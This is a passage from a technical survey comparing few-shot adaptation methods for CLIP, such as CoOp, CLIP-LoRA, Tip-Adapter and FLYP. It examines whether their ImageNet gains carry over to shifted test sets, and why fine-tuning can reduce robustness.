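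Fine-tuning CLIP's encoders on few images can sharply reduce accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image encoder on 16-shot ImageNet, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 18.3%. The training settings probably explain much of that drop. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of encoder while keeping the Tip-Adapter cache fixed, with a learning rate a thousand times lower than the one used to train the cache, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.0% to 62.8%. Fine-tuning both the image and text encoders at this lower rate reduced accuracy to 51.2%.

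*Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) introduced FLYP, which replaces cross-entropy with CLIP's original contrastive loss. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and trains both encoders to match the images in a batch with their captions. For ViT-B/16, this updates about 150 million weights. Training again starts from the zero-shot CLIP weights and could in principle change them to any values.

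Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, FLYP always computes its class vectors by running the class names through the text encoder, so the vectors change only when the encoder does. Its loss also compares each image with the captions in the batch rather than with all 1,000 classes. If a batch contains two images of lemons, the plain contrastive loss therefore treats each image's caption as wrong for the other, even though the captions are identical. *Finetune like you pretrain* reports that the method still beats more complicated ones, but leaves open why.

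LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way to change an encoder. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

The scaling factor γ is fixed. If $W$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, it contains 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 2, $B$ has two columns and $A$ has two rows, so the update needs only 3,072 numbers, but it can change the matrix's output in only two directions, though by any amount.

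*Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) introduces CLIP-LoRA, which applies rank-2 updates to the query, key and value matrices in every layer of both CLIP encoders. These matrices control how a transformer combines information from different words or image patches. For ViT-B/16, the updates have about 184,000 trained parameters.

CLIP-LoRA trains with cross-entropy and puts "a photo of a" before each class name. The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the first predictions are exactly those of zero-shot CLIP with the same phrase. After training, one can add the updates to the original matrices, so the adapted model needs no more memory or computation than CLIP.

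Zanella and Ben Ayed found that making the update larger, by adapting more matrices at a high rank, could lower accuracy on ImageNet.

### Comparing the designs

The table gives figures for ViT-B/16 on 16-shot ImageNet. Most of the counts are the author's own arithmetic from the designs described above.

| Method | What changes | Trained numbers | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, four vectors | Class vectors, through shared context | 2,048 | Zero-shot CLIP, if the context starts as "a photo of a" |
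| CoCoOp | Class vectors, differently for each image | 35,000 | Near zero-shot CLIP |
| MaPLe, three layers | Class vectors and image features | 1.2 million | CLIP with extra vectors in both encoders |
| Linear classifier from text vectors | Each class vector separately | 512,000 | Zero-shot CLIP |
| TaskRes | Each class vector separately | 512,000 | Zero-shot CLIP |
| CLIP-Adapter | Image features | 131,000, with 128 middle units | Zero-shot CLIP blended with a random network |
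| Tip-Adapter | Class scores | 0 | Zero-shot CLIP plus the cache |
| Tip-Adapter-F | Class scores | 8.2 million | Tip-Adapter |
| CLIP-LoRA | Both encoders, in a few directions | 184,000 | Zero-shot CLIP |
| Full fine-tuning | Image encoder and classifier | 86 million | Zero-shot CLIP, if the classifier starts from text vectors |
| FLYP | Both encoders | 150 million | Zero-shot CLIP |

The number of trained parameters is a poor predictor of how far a method can move from zero-shot CLIP. CLIP-LoRA trains fewer parameters than a linear classifier, but it can change the image features, which a linear classifier can't. Tip-Adapter-F trains 16 times as many parameters as the linear classifier, yet its output still includes the full zero-shot score.

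Researchers still use several of these designs. *MSGCoOp* extends CoOp with several prompts and information from language models. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) starts from CoCoOp but gives the Meta-Net other information instead of image features. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) covers CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe. *GLAD* (2025) follows CLIP-LoRA in using low-rank updates, and *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) uses fully fine-tuned CLIP as a comparison.

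### Who chooses the settings, and with which images?

Every method has hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps, or α and β. They largely determine how much the adapted model differs from zero-shot CLIP.

Like Wang and colleagues, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues object that several adapter papers apparently made these choices with labelled images that a few-shot user wouldn't have. *CLIP-Adapter*, for example, describes searching for the best α on each dataset and reporting the best result. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues write "apparently" because the evidence for other methods is less direct.

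To test how much this matters, they found the best settings for each method on each dataset, using the whole test set. They then applied each method's settings from one dataset to another and compared the results with their linear classifier, which starts from text vectors. The adapters lost up to 21% relative to this baseline and beat it only with settings tuned to the target dataset.

In a second experiment, they kept each method's settings the same on all 11 datasets. The table shows the average accuracy with a ResNet-50.

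| | 1 shot (%) | 16 shots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier from text vectors | 61.3 | 74.4 |
| TaskRes, enhanced version | 61.4 | 74.4 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 58.4 | 73.4 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 60.3 | 71.4 |
| Tip-Adapter | 58.9 | 64.6 |

TaskRes matched the linear classifier, which is expected if the two are nearly the same method. The objection therefore applies more to CLIP-Adapter and Tip-Adapter, whose results depend heavily on how much weight they give the few-shot examples relative to the original CLIP model.

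But a single fixed setting can also make a method look worse than it is. With ViT-B/16 on 16-shot ImageNet, Tip-Adapter-F scored 73.7% in Zhang and colleagues' tests but only 51.7% with the fixed settings. With a ResNet-50, the gap was much smaller, 65.5% against 62.3%. The fixed settings evidently suited the ResNet-50 far better than the ViT-B/16, so the 51.7% is a poor guide to what a careful user would get.

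A fairer compromise is to set aside a few labelled images for choosing settings and count them toward the total allowed. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues compared Tip-Adapter, with up to four such images per class, with a linear classifier that trained on all the images. With one training image per class, the linear classifier scored 64.9% and Tip-Adapter 63.3%, but with 16 they were almost level, at 75.0% and 75.1%. Even a small validation set therefore removes much of Tip-Adapter's deficit.

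Zanella and Ben Ayed use the same CLIP-LoRA settings for every dataset instead of tuning them for each one. This removes most of the problem with per-dataset tuning, but perhaps not all of it, because they compared ranks and choices of which matrices to adapt on ImageNet and two other datasets that also appear in their main results.

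## Do gains on ImageNet carry over to the shifted test sets?

Gains on ImageNet carry over in part. With 16 labelled photographs per class, common few-shot methods raise the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by about 4 to 8 points on ImageNet and about 3 to 5 on ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the changes range from a gain of more than 4 points to a loss of nearly 2. Many of the gains disappear when the methods are compared with a zero-shot CLIP that uses better text.

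### Sixteen photographs per class

The best evidence comes from a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who ran most of the methods themselves with the same backbone and training images. They chose settings and stopping points by accuracy on ImageNet validation images, which may slightly inflate the ImageNet gains. They did not use the shifted sets to make these choices.

| 16-shot accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of the four shifted sets |
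|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, one phrase | 66.75 | 60.91 | 73.99 | 47.53 | 46.16 | 57.15 |
| Zero-shot, CuPL | 69.64 | 63.37 | 77.07 | 50.68 | 49.03 | 60.04 |
| CoOp | 71.69 | 64.34 | 75.21 | 50.20 | 47.20 | 59.24 |
| CoCoOp* | 71.02 | 64.07 | 76.18 | 50.63 | 48.75 | 59.91 |
| MaPLe | 71.15 | 64.49 | 77.58 | 50.91 | 48.69 | 60.42 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 71.61 | 64.05 | 73.53 | 47.87 | 46.66 | 58.03 |
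| Tip-Adapter-F | 73.64 | 65.44 | 76.66 | 48.53 | 47.88 | 59.63 |
| Linear classifier | 73.74 | 65.09 | 77.86 | 49.12 | 49.07 | 60.29 |
| Full fine-tuning | 72.81 | 65.62 | 78.40 | 51.89 | 49.27 | 61.29 |
| FLYP | 74.33 | 65.50 | 74.43 | 45.75 | 47.28 | 58.24 |
| DMN-ZS* | 72.25 | 65.17 | 78.55 | 58.28 | 53.20 | 63.80 |

An asterisk marks a row that Wang and colleagues copied from the method's own paper. Unlike the other methods, DMN-ZS also keeps a memory of the test images, so its large lead on ImageNet-A doesn't come from a fair comparison.

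Compared with the single phrase, the linear classifier gains 7.0 points on ImageNet, 4.2 on ImageNet-V2, 3.9 on ImageNet-R and 1.6 on ImageNet-A. This is a much better result than Radford and colleagues got with their 16-shot classifiers. The backbones differ, but the main reason is probably that this classifier starts from the text vectors, while theirs learned from photographs alone.

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which method will do best on other images. FLYP has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the methods that do not adapt to test images, 7.6 points above the single phrase, but it gains only 0.4 points on ImageNet-R and loses 1.8 on ImageNet-A. MaPLe gains only 4.4 points on ImageNet, yet it has the second-highest average on the shifted test sets among the methods that Wang and colleagues ran for this table.

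16-shot full fine-tuning raises accuracy on all four shifted sets, including by 4.4 points on ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning the same backbone on all of ImageNet lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 13 points, but the 16-shot training was much less intensive. Wang and colleagues set the image encoder's learning rate to 10⁻⁶, one thirtieth of the rate that Wortsman and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models also did best after about 10 passes through the data, or 160,000 training examples, compared with 12.8 million for 10 passes through all of ImageNet.

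Whether FLYP or full fine-tuning does better also depends on the amount of training data. With the whole ImageNet training set, FLYP scores 49.6% on ImageNet-A and full fine-tuning 35.2%, according to results listed by Kim and colleagues. At 16 shots, full fine-tuning leads by 6 points. So the 16-shot result doesn't mean that FLYP's contrastive loss is inherently less robust. The learning rate and length of training may matter as much as the loss.

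### Which zero-shot score is the baseline?

All the gains so far are relative to a zero-shot classifier with one phrase per class, the weakest of the three common baselines. The 80-phrase ensemble that Kim and colleagues use averages 59.5% accuracy on the same four shifted sets, and CuPL's descriptions average 60.0%. The table shows how the gain in average accuracy on these sets depends on the baseline.

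| 16-shot method | Against one phrase (points) | Against the 80-phrase ensemble (points) | Against CuPL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | +2.1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| MaPLe | +3.3 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| CLIP-Adapter | +0.9 | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | +2.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Linear classifier | +3.1 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | +4.1 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| FLYP | +1.1 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

The choice of baseline can matter even more on individual test sets. On ImageNet-R, CoOp scores 75.21%, which is 1.2 points above the single phrase's score but 2.4 points below the ensemble's 77.6%. A paper could therefore report the same trained model as a success or a failure on renditions.

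Wang and colleagues list 19 earlier adaptation methods at 16 shots. Nine of them have lower average accuracy than CuPL on the shifted test sets, although eight of those nine beat it on ImageNet. For someone who cares mainly about unfamiliar images, improving the text prompts would work as well as or better than these eight methods, and it needs no labelled photographs.

The right baseline for choosing between methods is the best zero-shot classifier available, but the right baseline for measuring the effect of training is the classifier that training started from. MaPLe's text starts from "a photo of a", so the single phrase is close to a fair baseline for it. The linear classifier starts from the 80-phrase ensemble. Compared with that ensemble, it gains 5.4 points on ImageNet, 3.2 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.3 on ImageNet-R, and loses 1.0 on ImageNet-A. Two teams measured these scores, so differences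 of a few tenths of a point may come from image processing. Even so, most of the linear classifier's apparent gain on ImageNet-R probably comes from the 80 phrases it started with.

### From 4 to 16 photographs per class

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 4 and 8 photographs per class. Using more photographs raised ImageNet accuracy for every method in the table below, but it changed average accuracy on the shifted test sets only slightly and sometimes lowered it.

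| | ImageNet, 4 shots (%) | 8 shots (%) | 16 shots (%) | Shifted average, 4 shots (%) | 8 shots (%) | 16 shots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 70.29 | 70.80 | 71.69 | 59.74 | 59.68 | 59.24 |
| MaPLe | 70.58 | 70.76 | 71.15 | 60.13 | 60.23 | 60.42 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 69.55 | 70.25 | 71.61 | 58.36 | 57.74 | 58.03 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 70.61 | 71.78 | 73.64 | 59.96 | 59.92 | 59.63 |
| Linear classifier | 71.44 | 72.45 | 73.74 | 59.55 | 59.77 | 60.29 |
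| Full fine-tuning | 70.93 | 71.74 | 72.81 | 60.70 | 61.05 | 61.29 |
| FLYP | 71.80 | 72.52 | 74.33 | 59.17 | 58.78 | 58.24 |

From 4 to 16 shots, Tip-Adapter-F gains 3.0 points on ImageNet but loses 0.3 on the shifted sets, and FLYP gains 2.5 but loses 0.9. Full fine-tuning and the linear classifier improve on both, but their averages on the shifted sets rise by only 0.6 and 0.7 points, about a third of their gains on ImageNet.

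After training on four photographs per class, the linear classifier is about 3 points more accurate on ImageNet than the 80-phrase ensemble it started from, but its average on the shifted sets, 59.55%, is almost exactly the same. Some improvement on ImageNet-V2 may be cancelling a loss on another shifted set, which an average can't show.

CoOp's decline from 59.74% to 59.24% is weaker evidence than it looks. When Wang and colleagues trained CoOp at 16 shots three times, using different photographs each time, its shifted average was 59.52% with a standard deviation of 0.28. Using that average instead of 59.24%, the decline is only 0.2 points. FLYP's decline is more believable because its score falls at each step and its three-run average is 58.26% with a standard deviation of only 0.13.

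### Effective robustness at 16 shots

By the straight-line trend of Recht and colleagues, a standard ImageNet model that gained 7.0 points on ImageNet would gain about 7.8 on ImageNet-V2. The linear classifier gained 4.2. Its effective robustness is

$$65.09 - (1.11 \times 73.74 - 20.2) = +3.4$$

compared with +7.0 for zero-shot CLIP with one phrase. The logit trend of Andreassen and colleagues gives nearly the same answers, +3.7 and +7.1. Sixteen photographs per class therefore remove about half of CLIP's margin over standard models on this test.

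Of the other methods, FLYP keeps 3.2 points of effective robustness, Tip-Adapter-F 3.9, CLIP-Adapter 4.8, CoOp and full fine-tuning 5.0, and MaPLe 5.7. Methods that gain more on ImageNet mostly keep less. Full fine-tuning is a partial exception, since it has the same effective robustness as CoOp but 1.1 points higher ImageNet accuracy.

Training on much more data removes most of the remaining effective robustness. In the results listed by Kim and colleagues, this backbone reaches 80.7% on ImageNet and 70.4% on ImageNet-V2 after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, an effective robustness of about +1. The 16-shot version is less accurate on ImageNet-V2, at 65.6%, but its effective robustness is much higher.

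The few-shot comparisons don't include the 200-class ImageNet accuracies needed for the same calculation on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. But FLYP lost 1.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet-A, and its effective robustness there almost certainly fell by more than that.

### Other results with the same protocol

Kim and colleagues use the stronger zero-shot baseline and compare their own method on 16-shot ImageNet with CoOp, CoCoOp, an adapter called RepAdapter, and CLIPood, which fine-tunes the whole image encoder. The four earlier methods beat zero-shot CLIP by 2.7 to 3.6 points on ImageNet and by 2.2 to 3.0 on ImageNet-V2, but they are 0.4 to 2.4 points worse on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, CoOp is 0.4 points worse than zero-shot CLIP and the other three are up to 1.0 point better.

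The averages in that comparison hide this pattern because they cover different test sets. Kim and colleagues give zero-shot CLIP a shifted average of 58.4% over five sets, including ObjectNet, but the few-shot averages cover only four. On those four, zero-shot CLIP averages 59.5%, so CoOp's 59.3% is a loss of 0.2 points rather than a gain of 0.9.

Two papers from March 2026 follow the usual protocol and compare against the weaker baseline, a single phrase. One of them, *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), introduces EvoPrompt, which learns prompts for both encoders and penalises changes to CLIP's features. EvoPrompt gains 5.4 points over the single phrase on ImageNet and 3.5 to 3.9 on each of the four shifted sets. These gains are more even than the linear classifier's, but they would be smaller against a stronger text baseline.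 On ImageNet-R, for example, EvoPrompt's 77.9% is only 0.3 points above the 80-phrase ensemble.

The other paper, *HeBA* (Islam, 2026), trains small modules inside both encoders. Its shifted average is 60.26%, 3.1 points above the single phrase. But its prompts include CuPL's descriptions, and CuPL alone scores 60.04% without training in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. If CuPL's text helps HeBA as much as it helps plain CLIP, almost all of the gain under distribution shift comes from the text. HeBA is 1.9 points better than CuPL on ImageNet but 0.5 points worse on ImageNet-R.

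These two papers report identical results, to the second decimal, for CoOp, CoCoOp, MaPLe and two other earlier methods. Separate training runs are very unlikely to match this closely, so the results must come from older papers and are not a replication. Comparing a new method with them mixes differences in method with differences in code, tuning and training images. When Wang and colleagues retrained CoOp, its results on individual test sets differed from the older ones by up to 0.8 points.

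### Differences too small to interpret

Many of the gaps between published methods are no larger than the effect of choosing different training photographs. If two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over three independent runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{3}}$$

Over three runs, MaPLe averages 60.24% on the shifted sets (standard deviation 0.29) and the linear classifier averages 60.29% (standard deviation 0.09). The two are tied, because the difference of 0.05 points is well within its standard error of 0.18. Full fine-tuning averages 61.27% (standard deviation 0.08), which is about 1.0 point higher than the linear classifier. The standard error of that difference is 0.07, so the lead is clear for these settings.

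Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A 95% interval for the true value would run from about half to six times the measured value. It is safer to ignore differences smaller than about three standard errors. CoOp trails MaPLe by 0.7 points, which is barely more than that.

Scores vary most between runs on ImageNet-A, where the standard deviation is 0.62 points for FLYP, 0.58 for CLIP-Adapter and 0.70 for TaskRes. CLIP-Adapter's three-run average there is 47.65%, 0.1 points above the single phrase's score, so there is no sign of a gain or loss. FLYP's average of 45.43% is 2.1 points below the single phrase's score, far more than chance differences in the training photographs would explain.

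Settings can affect accuracy as much as random seeds do. Islam varied the number in HeBA that controls how strongly the trained modules affect CLIP's features when it classifies images. Without any retraining, average accuracy on the shifted test sets moved between 59.86% and 60.67%. The seven most recent methods Islam compares, including HeBA, span a range only slightly wider, from 59.91% to 60.84%. Islam also highlights HeBA's lead on ImageNet-A, where it scores 51.36% and the next best method scores 51.12%, a difference of 18 out of 7,500 photographs.

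Comparing two methods on the same training photographs makes smaller differences measurable. *LAMP* (2026) does this for a training-free method that combines predictions from several of CLIP's layers. With ViT-B/16 at 16 shots, the method beats a version that uses only CLIP's global image feature by 0.45 points on ImageNet-V2, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.84. The gain is probably real, but it could be anywhere from trivial to nearly a full point.

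### Newer backbones

Most of this evidence comes from one backbone, released in 2021. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, tested a few-shot linear classifier on newer ones. They start from a simple model in which a class's images scatter around an unknown average with variance σ², and the text vector misses that average with variance τ². The best estimate of the average, given *n* photographs with mean $\bar{x}$ and a text vector $t$, is then

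$$\frac{n\bar{x} + \kappa t}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

so a class name is worth κ photographs. On ten datasets other than ImageNet, the best value of κ was 4 for CLIP and 8 for PE-Core, an image encoder from Meta's Perception Encoder family. At 16 shots, the text would then have a weight of 20% for CLIP and 33% for PE-Core.

Their classifier, TASP, applies this idea to logistic regression on frozen features. It treats each class name as an extra training example and penalises distance from the zero-shot weights. The team chose TASP's settings on the ten other datasets, so neither ImageNet nor the shifted sets influenced them. The table shows the 16-shot results. The zero-shot row for SigLIP comes from *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of methods that adapt models during testing.

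| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 66.7 | 60.8 | 74.0 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, TASP | 72.1 | 64.1 | 75.0 | 47.6 | 47.4 | 58.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 75.7 | 68.4 | 89.3 | 45.1 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, TASP | 78.3 | 69.7 | 87.7 | 46.1 | 65.0 | 67.1 |
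| PE-Core ViT-B/16, TASP | 79.7 | 71.7 | 85.1 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 70.3 |
| PE-Core-L ViT-L/14, TASP | 84.7 | 78.2 | 93.9 | 88.1 | 71.0 | 82.8 |

SigLIP shows a similar pattern to CLIP. The photographs add 2.6 points on ImageNet and 1.3 on ImageNet-V2, but SigLIP loses 1.6 points each on renditions and sketches, and its average across the shifted test sets hardly changes. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 falls from about +4.6 to +3.0. The two SigLIP rows come from different teams, which may have used different prompts, so the losses on renditions and sketches are less certain than if both rows came from one study.

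The PE-Core models have no matching zero-shot row, so it is unclear how much the photographs raised or lowered their accuracy. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports an average zero-shot accuracy of 86.6% on ImageNet robustness tests, but that is a headline figure for the whole family and can't serve as a baseline for PE-Core-L on these four sets. Bensaid and colleagues also tested SigLIP 2, but only on the standard few-shot datasets, not the shifted ones.

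The backbone matters far more than the few-shot method. PE-Core-L with TASP scores 88.1% on ImageNet-A, 40 points more than CLIP ViT-B/16 with the same classifier. Much of that gap comes from the model's size and image resolution, because zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels already scores 77.7%. But PE-Core-L scores 10 points more than that model, and no ordinary method in the 16-shot comparison by Wang and colleagues changed ImageNet-A accuracy by half as much.

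Bensaid and colleagues also joined each backbone's features to those of DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions. For CLIP, this raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.9 points and the shifted average by 4.5, so a much larger share of the gain carried over than with most few-shot methods. DINOv3's developers gathered its training images by searching for ones similar to those in existing datasets. They do not list those datasets, so some of the gain may come from training on images similar to ImageNet's.

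Stronger backbones benefited less from adding DINOv3. Adding it to SigLIP raised accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-A but lowered it on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Adding it to PE-Core-L raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered accuracy on all four shifted sets, including by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A and 1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch.

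## Why can fitting ImageNet examples cost accuracy elsewhere?

Fitting CLIP to ImageNet can lower its accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A even as its ImageNet accuracy rises. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Training may damage the encoder's features or erase concepts it learned in pretraining. The classifier may learn cues or labelling habits that hold only in ImageNet. A handful of images may be too few to represent a class. These explanations lead to different predictions about which methods should lose accuracy, on which test sets, and whether more training images should help.

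### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) traces the accuracy loss to the *head*, the linear layer that turns features into class scores. In ordinary fine-tuning the head starts with random weights, so its early errors are large, and correcting them changes the encoder as well as the head. The encoder's features change most for images like the training images. The head is fitted to these changed features, so it works less well on other images, whose features have changed less.

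They prove this for a two-layer linear network. A matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features, and the head $v$ combines the features into a prediction, $v^{\top}Bx$. The rows of $X$ are the training inputs, $Y$ holds the correct outputs, and the loss is $\|XB^{\top}v - Y\|^2$. The argument has four steps:

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to $B$ is $2v(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X$, so each of its rows is a combination of training inputs.
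2. Take a direction $u$ at right angles to every training input. Then $Xu = 0$, the gradient has no component along $u$, and $Bu$ keeps its pretrained value throughout training.
3. In the directions that the training inputs do cover, $B$ keeps changing as long as the model makes errors.
4. The same head has to work with the changed and the unchanged features, and a head that fits one generally doesn't fit the other.

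As a toy example, suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and the pretrained feature already computes this sum, so $B = (1, 1)$ and the correct head is $v = 1$. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with output 1. If we freeze $B$ and train the head from zero, $v$ reaches 1 and the model is correct for every input.

Training $B$ and the head $v$ together with very small gradient steps keeps $b_1^2 - v^2$ at its starting value of 1, where $b_1$ is the first entry of $B$. Training stops when $b_1 v = 1$, which gives $b_1 = 1.27$ and $v = 0.79$. The second entry of $B$ is still 1, so the model predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). If the head had started at 1, there would have been no error to correct, so training would have changed nothing.

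In the general linear case, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the fine-tuned model's error under shift. The bound grows with the head's initial error and holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove the problem. If the pretrained features are good enough, a linear classifier on the frozen features does better.

Their experiments with CLIP ViT-B/16 are consistent with this. The table adds two better starting points for the head: the text vectors, which Wortsman and colleagues used, and a linear classifier trained beforehand, from the comparison in *TRACER* (2026). All the trained models used the full ImageNet training set.

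| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| Linear classifier, frozen encoder (Kumar and colleagues) | 79.7 | 70.6 | 45.7 |
| Full fine-tuning from a random head (Kumar and colleagues) | 81.7 | 52.4 | 27.8 |
| Full fine-tuning from text vectors (Wortsman and colleagues) | 81.3 | 65.6 | 36.7 |
| Full fine-tuning from a trained linear classifier (*TRACER*) | 82.4 | 72.8 | 49.3 |

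Fine-tuning with a random head lowered accuracy by 25 points on ImageNet-R and 22 on ImageNet-A. Starting from the text vectors roughly halved those losses, and starting from a trained classifier reduced them to 5 points and 1 point. This order matches the theory's prediction, but the rows come from three teams with different training settings, and accuracy under distribution shift depends heavily on the learning rate.

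Kumar and colleagues also measured how far features moved when they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise 17 kinds of animal. They tested it on other subtypes, such as polar bears after training on black bears. Features moved by an average distance of 0.0188 for images like the training set and 0.0167 for the shifted ones. Features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas the linear model has no movement at all in some directions. Training the head first cut both distances by a factor of nearly 20, which more strongly supports the claim that a bad head causes the movement.

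The theory also predicts that fine-tuning should beat a linear classifier when the pretrained features are poor or the shift is slight. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animal images, against 66% for the linear classifier. Fine-tuning also did better on ImageNet-V2, by 71.5% to 69.7%.

Later work has refined this account. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) finds that training the head first limits feature change by making the predictions more accurate and the head's weights larger. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) examines how far the image encoder's attention maps drift from the pretrained ones. It treats this drift as correlated with changes in performance, but leaves open whether the drift causes them.

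When the encoder is frozen, training changes $v$ but not $B$ in the notation above, so feature distortion cannot explain a loss of accuracy. The linear classifier in the table had a frozen encoder and still lost 7 points on ImageNet-R and 4 on ImageNet-A. CoOp, TaskRes and Tip-Adapter also keep the image features fixed, so any accuracy they lose must come from the class vectors or scores.

### Cues that hold only in ImageNet

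A classifier trained on photographs can use anything that helps separate the classes, including things that often appear alongside the object. This is possible even with a frozen encoder, because CLIP's features describe backgrounds and textures as well as objects. ImageNet's annotators left out drawings, so training rarely penalises a classifier for recognising a lion by its fur. If this explanation is right, fitting ImageNet examples should reduce accuracy on ImageNet-R, where textures change, and on ImageNet-A, where backgrounds are unusual, but rarely on ImageNet-V2.

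*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin et al., 2022) found 322 such cues in 233 ImageNet classes. For example, a bird feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and another 15% show part of one. ImageNet classifiers label pictures of feeders as hummingbirds when no hummingbird is present, even if there are bees on the feeder and "bee" is one of the classes. They also label graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus as koalas.

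To measure this, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 pictures for each of 100 cues, showing the cue without the object. The score is the chance that a classifier gives a higher class probability to a real picture of the object than to a picture of the cue alone. A ViT-B trained only on ImageNet scored 0.850. The same architecture scored 0.931 after training on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection, and 0.917 after further fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fine-tuning increased the reliance on cues only slightly. CLIP could behave differently, because it learns from captions instead of labels.

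Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, sorted the images within each class by how strongly such cues appear. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on images with weak cues, and accuracy tended to drop in the same classes in every model. They conclude that the training data matter far more than the training method. Refitting only the final linear layer on weak-cue images reduced the gap with little loss of overall accuracy. A classifier's reliance on cues therefore depends partly on its final layer, which a method that freezes the encoder can still change.

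*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison between linear classifiers trained on frozen CLIP's image features and CLIP's text vectors. It splits CLIP's image vectors into thousands of interpretable components, such as a texture or a piece of printed text, and estimates how much each one adds to a class score. The linear classifiers relied more on spurious cues, while the text vectors had more trouble with ambiguous words. In a skin-lesion task, a linear classifier relied on background features, and correcting this made it more robust. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how much relying on spurious cues lowers accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A.

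The evidence is less clear for fine-tuned CLIP. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. *StarFT* (2025) reports that CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet with FLYP did worse than zero-shot CLIP on the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. However, the test used phrases unlike those in fine-tuning, such as "a photo of a waterbird in the mountain", so the model may also have become worse at matching unfamiliar phrases. *FD-Align* (2023), which proposes a few-shot method, shows attention maps in which fully fine-tuned CLIP focuses less on the foreground, but a few such examples are weak evidence.

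Zero-shot CLIP also relies on such cues. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024), an open version of CLIP recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) disputes that backgrounds cause most of the accuracy drops on that benchmark, and points to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar animals. Even if zero-shot CLIP does use backgrounds, the cue explanation holds as long as ImageNet training adds cues that are less reliable than the ones CLIP learned from the web.

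### Learning how ImageNet assigns labels

A classifier fitted to ImageNet examples can learn which label ImageNet usually gives a photograph that shows both a desk and a mouse. That would help on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, which repeats ImageNet's labelling procedure. It would help less on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, whose designers avoided overlapping classes and pictures that show more than one class.

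*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) tests whether models learn ImageNet's labelling patterns. About 29% of the images its annotators relabelled show several objects or fit classes that are synonyms. The study compares models with an unbiased oracle, an imaginary classifier that knows all the valid labels of an image but not which one ImageNet uses. If ImageNet's label were picked at random from the valid ones, no model could beat the oracle. On 253 ambiguous classes, the best models of the time did beat it, so they must have learned which valid labels ImageNet tends to use.

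None of those models was zero-shot or few-shot CLIP. The nearest evidence is the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, which raised zero-shot SigLIP's accuracy about 2 points more than that of trained classifiers. If CLIP behaves similarly, about 2 points of a fitted classifier's gain on ImageNet could come from learning the dataset's labelling habits.

Labelling habits more easily explain why a gain on ImageNet doesn't carry over to other datasets than why accuracy on them falls. If a classifier learns to usually prefer "desk" over "mouse" when a picture shows both, this should barely affect how it labels a tattoo of a lion. For accuracy on ImageNet-R to fall by several points, the learned preferences would have to turn correct answers into wrong ones on pictures with only one sensible label.

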